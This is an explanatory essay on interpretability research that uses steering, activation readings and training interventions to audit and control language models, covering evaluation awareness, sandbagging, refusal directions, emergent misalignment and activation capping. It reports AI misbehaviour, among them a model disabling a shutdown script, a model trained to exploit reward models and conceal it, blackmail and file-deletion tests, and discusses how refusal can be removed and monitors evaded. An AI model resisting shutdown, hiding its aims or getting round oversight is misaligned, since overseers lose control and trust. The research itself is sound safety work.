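A feature's label is weak evidence of what the feature does. The feature for "fake or suspicious content", which had some of the strongest effects in longer audits, also promotes the word "fraud". Suppressing it might make the model less alert to real fraud as well as to fake scenarios. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that a feature for unsafe code also carried a negative association. Strengthening the feature stopped the model from searching for login credentials it had no permission to use, because the model recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also stopped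 the search, but because the model didn't consider searching.

The increase in cooperation with misuse is also open to doubt. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may recognise attempts at misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test. If so, the model would have the same suspicion about real attempts, and removing it would make the model look more dangerous than it is in deployment.

One check is to apply the same vector to realistic harmful requests that the model doesn't take for tests. If the vector is selective, the model should still refuse them. Another is to split the vector. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* uses a model trained to behave differently in tests to separate a steering direction into a part for recognising the situation and a part for choosing an action. Steering with only the first part would be closer to what the premise requires.

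#### Other routes for the belief

A model can stop mentioning tests without ceasing to recognise them. Anthropic checked for this in Opus 4.6 on the blackmail test using an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering nearly eliminated open mentions of a test, but unspoken awareness fell only from 98% of transcripts to 62%, according to the LessWrong post. The second premise fails for this model and test, so the near-zero rate of blackmail under steering doesn't show how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test.

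These percentages may understate the effect of steering. The oracle read 50 tokens per transcript, and a transcript counted as aware if any reading was positive. If the readings were independent, a rate of 98% would correspond to positive readings at $1-0.02^{1/50}$, or 7.5%, of tokens, and 62% to $1-0.38^{1/50}$, or 1.9%. The rate per token would then have fallen by three quarters. Real readings are probably not independent, but the size of the effect can depend on the level at which it is measured, so an auditor should report both the transcript and token rates.

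To check for remaining routes, the auditor can steer the model and then measure awareness with a method that wasn't used to build the vector. Jiang's refitted probes serve the same purpose for deleted directions. Evidence from steering and evidence from readings must not depend entirely on each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to help validate their readings, so relying on those readings alone to validate steering would be circular. Their comparisons with ordinary coding work and more realistic prompts provide independent support.

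#### Damage from steering

If any strong steering made a model misbehave, the results would not be evidence about evaluation awareness. The main evidence against this is that the random vectors caused no misbehaviour on the honeypots in Sonnet 4.5. But the random vectors matched the length of only the ten feature vectors. They did not match the four vectors from contrasting prompts, which varied in length and included the one that led the model to delete the files.

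Shafran and Geva's measurements of capacity showed that matching the vectors by length isn't always enough. The sentences about trains are a better control because they go through the same construction. A stricter control would match the vectors by how much they disturb the output on unrelated text.

Another check is whether steering damages the model's general ability. Steering Opus 4.6 in this way had no significant effect on two sets of biology questions, so it didn't cause broad damage. Subtler damage is harder to exclude. When the steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files, it didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual for misbehaviour in unsteered runs. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take whatever actions were available without considering the ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning.

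An auditor can avoid unnatural activations by making the scenario more realistic instead of steering. This changes more of the input and may not remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but its weaknesses differ from those of steering. If both methods produce a similar change in behaviour, the result is more credible.

#### Models that notice steering

Steering might also restore the suspicion the auditor was trying to remove, because a model that detects an intervention in its activations could infer that researchers are studying it.

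Models can learn to detect concept vectors injected into them. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors for concepts such as "London" into seven models and fine-tuned each to report whether an injection had occurred and what it represented. On 121 concepts absent from the training data, the best model detected 95.5% of injections and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the seven reported an injection when there was none. Before this training, detection rates were between 0% and 8.1%.

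The skill was fairly narrow. Gemma 2 9B detected almost no weak injections, and its detection rate depended on how closely a vector resembled those used in training. It detected 91% of directions from logistic regression probes, which were similar to the training vectors, but only 1% of directions from principal component analysis, which were much less similar.

Noticing the steering didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after the training than before. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. The rates rose partly because the trained models stayed fluent under strong steering, while the original models often produced garbled text that didn't count as the intended answer.

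This is a modest threat to current audits, because the models had to be trained specifically to detect injections. It could become more serious if a model could detect them and also had a reason to behave differently under study. An auditor can test for this ability by injecting known vectors at the strength used in the audit and asking the model what it notices. This test relies on honest answers, so it is useful to also check the activations for signs that the model recognizes it is being tested.

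### A cause confirmed in the training data

Auditors can also use readings of activations to generate hypotheses, then test them by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder to five such transcripts, each with an answer in a different language. In all five, its explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model began to write in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

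In the Russian case, the word "vodka" in the prompt does not seem to have caused the model to answer in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to be treating the user as a Russian speaker on almost no evidence.

This suggested that someone had translated foreign-language training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. That fault would have trained the model to guess a hidden native language from slight clues. The researchers later found training examples of this kind.

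The training data confirm the hypothesis independently, since the examples exist whether or not the autoencoder's explanations are accurate. They don't prove that the fault caused every switch; retraining without the faulty examples would test that directly. But an auditor who finds such examples has good reason to correct them, even without having shown that any component was necessary or sufficient. If the explanation had been inaccurate, the auditor would only have wasted time searching.

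### Claims that nothing else is at work

The fourth question is much harder. Anthropic looked for signs that Opus 4.6 was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on biology questions. Steering against the vectors for evaluation awareness and refusal didn't significantly change the model's scores. This is evidence against sandbagging that depends on those vectors. The model could still be sandbagging through another mechanism, or through the same one if the steering was incomplete.

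An audit can easily miss a problem, as a test with a planted one shows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents and had also learned to conceal what it was doing. For the audit, they gave an AI auditor various tools and asked it to find the root cause of the model's behavior.

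With the natural language autoencoder, the auditor could succeed without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea connecting them. The choice of layer also mattered. A natural language autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network produced explanations that mentioned reward models, but one trained two thirds of the way through did not. An auditor who had used only sparse autoencoders, or only the later layer, could have concluded that the quirks had no common motive.

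Auditors can put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves, but only for prompts like those they tested. If a model doesn't misbehave on any of 100 independent prompts, its true rate of misbehavior on such prompts could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/100}$, or about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 50 prompts, the limit is almost 6%. Neither limit applies to prompts containing a backdoor trigger that was absent from the tests.

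Planted problems allow a similar calculation for the audit itself. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and the audit finds 80% of planted ones and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive falls to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.2+0.9}\approx 2.2\%.$$

If motives that arise naturally are harder to find and the audit detects only 30% of them, the chance falls only to $0.07/0.97$, or about 7.2%. The detection rate for natural motives is therefore crucial, but tests on planted motives give only a rough indication of it.

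## What controlling behaviour requires

An engineer who wants to induce a behaviour needs only one route that produces it on the inputs of interest, but preventing the behaviour requires dealing with every route by which the model could produce it. The engineer can either disable a set of components that is jointly necessary for the behaviour or push the output away from it strongly enough to override any remaining routes.

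Both options appear in the two-head model with $s=a_1+a_2+c-4$, where setting $c$ to 3 was enough to induce answer A on input B. Zeroing one head does not prevent answer A on input A, but zeroing both heads does, and so does setting $c$ to $-7$. The table adds a new input, on which both heads output 8, and the unrelated yes-or-no question, whose score is $c+4$.

| Intervention | Score on input A | Score on the new input | Score on the unrelated question |
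|---|---|---|---|
| None | $+6$ | $+12$ | $+4$ |
| Zero one head | $+1$ | $+4$ | $+4$ |
| Zero both heads | $-4$ | $-4$ | $+4$ |
| Set $c$ to $-7$ | $-1$ | $+5$ | $-3$ |
| Zero one head and set $c$ to $-2$ | $-1$ | $+2$ | $+2$ |

The push of $-7$ fails on the new input because the heads are more active there, and it also changes the unrelated answer to no. Choosing a large enough push requires knowing how strongly the model can favour the behaviour. Zeroing both heads works however active they are, but it requires knowing every route to the behaviour. If some input raised $c$ to 5, the score without the heads would be $0+0+5-4=+1$, and the model would answer A again. Combining the two methods can reduce side effects. With one head zeroed, a push of $-2$ is enough on input A and does not change the unrelated answer.

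Preventing a behaviour tends to be harder than inducing one because of what usually counts as success. Inducing a behaviour typically means getting a particular output on a known range of prompts, whereas preventing one means ruling out a whole class of outputs, often on prompts written by people who are looking for a failure. In a model with only two answers, preventing answer A is the same as inducing answer B, and doing either on every possible input would be equally hard. Redundancy also hinders prevention more than induction, and it is one reason why steering two of Phi-4's late layers so rarely changed the sign it wrote.

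### Refusal: one direction or many

Developers want models to keep refusing harmful requests, so redundancy in the mechanism for refusal would be an advantage. But in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in the chat models they tested depended heavily on one direction in the activations. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it greatly reduced refusals of harmful ones. They describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The removal is evidence of necessity on the requests they tested, and the addition is evidence of control, but neither shows that no other direction has the same effects.

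In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that pass both tests. They also found cones of such directions, where a cone contains every sum of positive multiples of a few basis directions. Even when two directions are perpendicular, removing one can change how strongly later layers express the other. The researchers therefore searched for directions that do not affect each other in this way, and still found more than one.

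Finding several such directions does not show that refusal has a backup. If refusal had backup directions, it would survive until all of them were removed. If removing any one of the directions stops refusal, they instead resemble the heads in the two-head model with the offset at $-8$. Each of those heads passes both tests, but answer A is fragile because it needs both heads.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for eleven kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, and others concerned requests that were too vague, beyond the model's abilities or based on the assumption that it is human. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. The researchers balanced their test prompts so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful requests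 and half of the harmless ones.

In Gemma-2-9B, steering along any of the eleven directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on both harmful and harmless requests. Each direction therefore controlled whether the model refused, but with almost no selectivity. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusal. One made the model stress that it is not human, while others made it mention illegality or say that it did not understand.

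Removing a single direction had a much smaller effect. In Gemma, it ended between 0% and 14% of refusals, depending on the direction, although the range was much wider in a Qwen model. In Joad and colleagues' second test, removing the direction for safety refusals ended most of these but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on other kinds of request. The two tests are hard to reconcile fully, because the second implies a larger effect on safety refusals than the first. Both suggest that no single direction covers every kind of refusal.

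A model could have several refusal directions without having a backup for any of them. For example, it could use one to refuse a dangerous request and another to refuse an impossible one. Joad and colleagues think the kinds of refusal share a core of sparse autoencoder features and add others that are specific to a style or subject. In support of this, removing a direction estimated from all eleven kinds together reduced refusals much more broadly.

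Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it along different directions. A model could therefore still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safeguards, had suppressed the refusal. A monitor that reads the harmfulness direction could then flag the request even though the model no longer refuses it.

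### Adding and removing a misalignment persona

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (July 2026) tested whether a single direction is responsible in Qwen2.5-32B. They used two main sets of training examples. In one, the model answers ordinary coding requests with code containing security flaws that the examples never mention. In the other, it gives openly harmful medical advice. They then asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, and a second language model judged whether the answers were coherent and misaligned.

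The direction was the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. The test of sufficiency was to transplant it into models that shared only their original pretraining with the source and so had never been trained on the insecure code. On average, 2.83% of a recipient's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same length. In a sample of 800, that is about 23 answers against 9. On twenty other questions, one of the recipients gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% for a random direction.

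The effect is small but seems real. The evidence comes from three training runs; a fourth produced only one misaligned answer, which was not enough to estimate a direction. Because the experimenters chose how much of the direction to add, the transplant is more like steering than like restoring an activation from a matched run.

The test of necessity required a model with enough misbehaviour to remove, so it used one trained on the medical advice. Deleting that model's own persona direction from a band of layers lowered its rate of misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, while random deletions left the rate near 22%. Deleting the direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the text less coherent. This lower figure is hard to interpret because only coherent answers can count as misaligned, so garbled text also lowers the rate.

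Drake and Eberstadt limit their claim of necessity because the deletion reduced the misbehaviour without eliminating it, and because they tested it only on the medical model. An engineer who used the deletion to prevent the misbehaviour would still get one misaligned answer in ten.

The two tests also used different directions, since the transplanted direction came from models trained on insecure code. Deleting that direction from the medical model did not reduce the misbehaviour. Transplanting the medical direction into the base model had only a modest effect, which stood out clearly from the controls only at the highest strength. The study therefore does not show that any one direction is both sufficient and necessary for this behaviour. Its results are consistent with a set of partly overlapping directions, each tied to particular training data.

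A third direction shows the asymmetry most clearly. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, built from descriptions of the trait. Drake and Eberstadt used this method to build a misalignment vector from the original model, without any data from the fine-tuned ones. Adding it induced misalignment in all three recipients they tried. It raised the original chat model's misalignment rate to 11.5%, while the insecure-code direction, at the same length, produced no misaligned answers in 800. But deleting the persona vector from the medical model did not help. The model's misalignment rate was 27.3%, compared with 10.1% when they deleted its own direction in the same experiment. Drake and Eberstadt do not claim that the persona vector is necessary.

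### Steering during training

Developers can also use a direction during training to try to prevent a model from acquiring an unwanted trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mentions this use of persona vectors, alongside monitoring a model's traits and detecting changes after fine-tuning. In preventative steering, as Drake and Eberstadt describe it, the developer adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning, which removes the pressure on the weights to produce the trait themselves.

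Suppose a model can imitate its training examples most easily when its activation along the direction is 5. If the developer adds 2 at every training step, the weights learn to supply only 3, and the activation falls to 3 when the steering stops. If the developer subtracts 2 instead, the weights learn to supply 7, and the finished model has more of the trait than it would have had without steering.

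Drake and Eberstadt observed this reversal. They subtracted the persona direction while training models on the bad medical advice, using three runs for each model size.

| Model | Misaligned answers, no steering | Steering away from the persona | Steering along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

With the insecure code, removing the direction during training did reduce misalignment. Among coherent answers in prose, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when the researchers removed a random direction. They think the two datasets gave different results because the persona is only a shortcut for learning insecure code, so a model that can't use it finds another solution. With the medical advice, they think the persona is part of a larger solution that training preserves.

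Drake and Eberstadt also used LoRA and deleted the direction in the insecure-code runs, but updated every weight and subtracted a fixed amount in the medical runs. In the arithmetic above, weights can offset a subtraction by supplying more, but they can't offset a deletion, because the reading is zero whatever they supply. The choice of intervention might therefore explain much of the contrast, and testing both interventions on the same data would help settle this.

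A simpler measure, called inoculation, worked better than either. Drake and Eberstadt added text to the training prompts that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise the user had asked for. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero, and two repeats also gave zero. The model also wrote insecure code less often, so inoculation weakened the narrow skill as well as the broad misbehaviour.

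### Capping activations as a safeguard

Steering a model by a constant amount affects every input, including those on which it would have behaved well. Lu and colleagues propose a safeguard that acts only when an activation leaves its normal range. They asked three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 275 characters, such as an analyst, a bard and a demon. For each model, they subtracted the average activation during role-play from the average when the model answered in its usual character as a helpful assistant. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how closely the model keeps to that usual character.

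Models drifted away from this character in conversations about their own consciousness and in those with emotionally vulnerable users. To stop this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading $\tau$ along the axis $v$, a vector of length one, and changed each activation $h$ to

$$h' = h - \min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)\,v.$$

With $\tau=3$, a correction of $+2$ raises an activation's reading from 1 to 3, while an activation with a reading of 5 stays the same. This is called activation capping, although here it sets a floor. Its advantage over a constant push is clear in the two-head model, where limiting the sum $a_1+a_2$ to at most 3 gives a score of $-1$ on both input A and the new input and leaves input B unchanged.

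Lu and colleagues tested capping in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to take on a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of readings in their role-play data, which is close to the average reading for the ordinary assistant.

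Capping had to act on several neighbouring layers at once to be useful, probably because later layers can undo a single correction. If capping restores the reading to 3 at one layer and the next layer subtracts 2, the reading is back at 1 unless capping acts again. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The researchers chose these settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they report, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

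They also replayed several long conversations with capping. In one, Qwen had originally encouraged a simulated user's belief that they were awakening a conscious AI, and told the user they were not losing touch with reality. With capping, its answers were more cautious. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its reply identified the distress and suggested contact with other people. The user's messages stayed the same in each replay, so these cases don't show how a real user would have responded to the changed answers.

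The safeguard controls the reading on the axis, which is only loosely related to harm. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model a character in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The first-turn reading correlated with the rate of harmful responses at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon characters had readings about equally far from the assistant's, but the demon gave more harmful responses. Readings near the assistant end very rarely preceded harmful responses, but the tests covered only jailbreaks that work through a character. An attack that left the model in its assistant role would not trigger the cap.

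A 60% reduction is also less useful against a persistent attacker than with ordinary users. Suppose each jailbreak attempt succeeds 50% of the time without capping and 20% of the time with it. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds falls only from 99.9% to $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The reduction in the average rate matters more for users who drift into a harmful conversation by accident, and capping may be most useful for them.

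Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models or models trained to reason before answering. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for a simpler tool in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose individual neurons by examining what activates them and what they add to the output. In open models, these neurons steered behaviour about as well as directions found by training, without labelled examples.

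Their results on prevention are less encouraging. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge instead of removing it. The methods that also worked on new questions appeared to act like a backdoor, with certain inputs triggering the poor performance. A low test score therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, as with the unlearning methods described earlier.

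### Is a working intervention enough?

Some researchers argue that interpretability should be judged by whether its interventions work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's team gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks. One reason is self-repair, which makes the results of causal interventions hard to interpret. The team now looks for a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for the safety problem it cares about, and tries the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness, where a vector from a single pair of prompts did at least as well as sparse autoencoder features. Anthropic's researchers only partly understood what was happening inside the model, but the DeepMind team considers that understanding sufficient.

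*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes another of the team's examples, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and could disable a script that would shut it down. It sometimes disabled the script even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the problems, the model always complied. The team ended the investigation there, without examining any activations.

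Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would also account for that success but fail elsewhere. They cite model edits that stop working when someone rewords the prompt, and steering vectors whose strength is wrong for unfamiliar inputs. They argue that a developer who doesn't know why an intervention works can't predict when it will stop working. They accept that a steering vector can be useful for controlling behaviour, but they want further evidence before concluding that the model uses the corresponding concept.

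The steering experiments during training support Joshi and colleagues. Deleting a persona direction from a finished model reduces misbehaviour, but subtracting it during training backfires. A developer who knew that preventative steering works by relieving pressure on the weights could have predicted this, because subtraction increases that pressure. Tests on finished models could not have shown how training responds to an intervention, and might have led a developer to expect subtraction to help.

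Knowing about a mechanism does not guarantee control either. Google DeepMind's team expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data because people could interpret them, but they mostly did not. Joshi and colleagues reply that the failure was predictable because the training data had not settled which features should carry over. That may be true, but it helps developers little unless they can check in advance whether the data are good enough. If researchers diagnose the problem only after a failure, they learn no more than they would have by testing on new data.

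The disagreement is narrower in practice than it sounds. Google DeepMind's team warns that a method can succeed on a proxy task by exploiting the task's quirks, as a lie detector would if it caught only models that openly admit to lying. The team also says that the hard part of suppressing evaluation awareness is verifying that the change in behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention. Checking this requires the same controls as any other causal claim. In the shutdown case, the team also relied on a causal explanation, that the instructions conflicted, and tested it by changing the instructions.

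How much explanation a developer needs depends on the kind of control. To induce a harmless behaviour, such as writing in Chinese, on a known range of prompts, the developer only needs to measure the effect and side effects on a fair sample of those prompts. Steering often fails on some prompts, but the developer can count the failures and decide whether to accept them. To prevent a dangerous behaviour on prompts that other people choose, the developer also needs a reason to believe that the tests have covered the ways the model could still produce the behaviour. Finding a component that affects the behaviour doesn't provide this, however well the developer understands it.

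Even simple methods depend on conditions that can change. The Gemini investigation worked because the model wrote down the confusion affecting its behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. That work includes monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.
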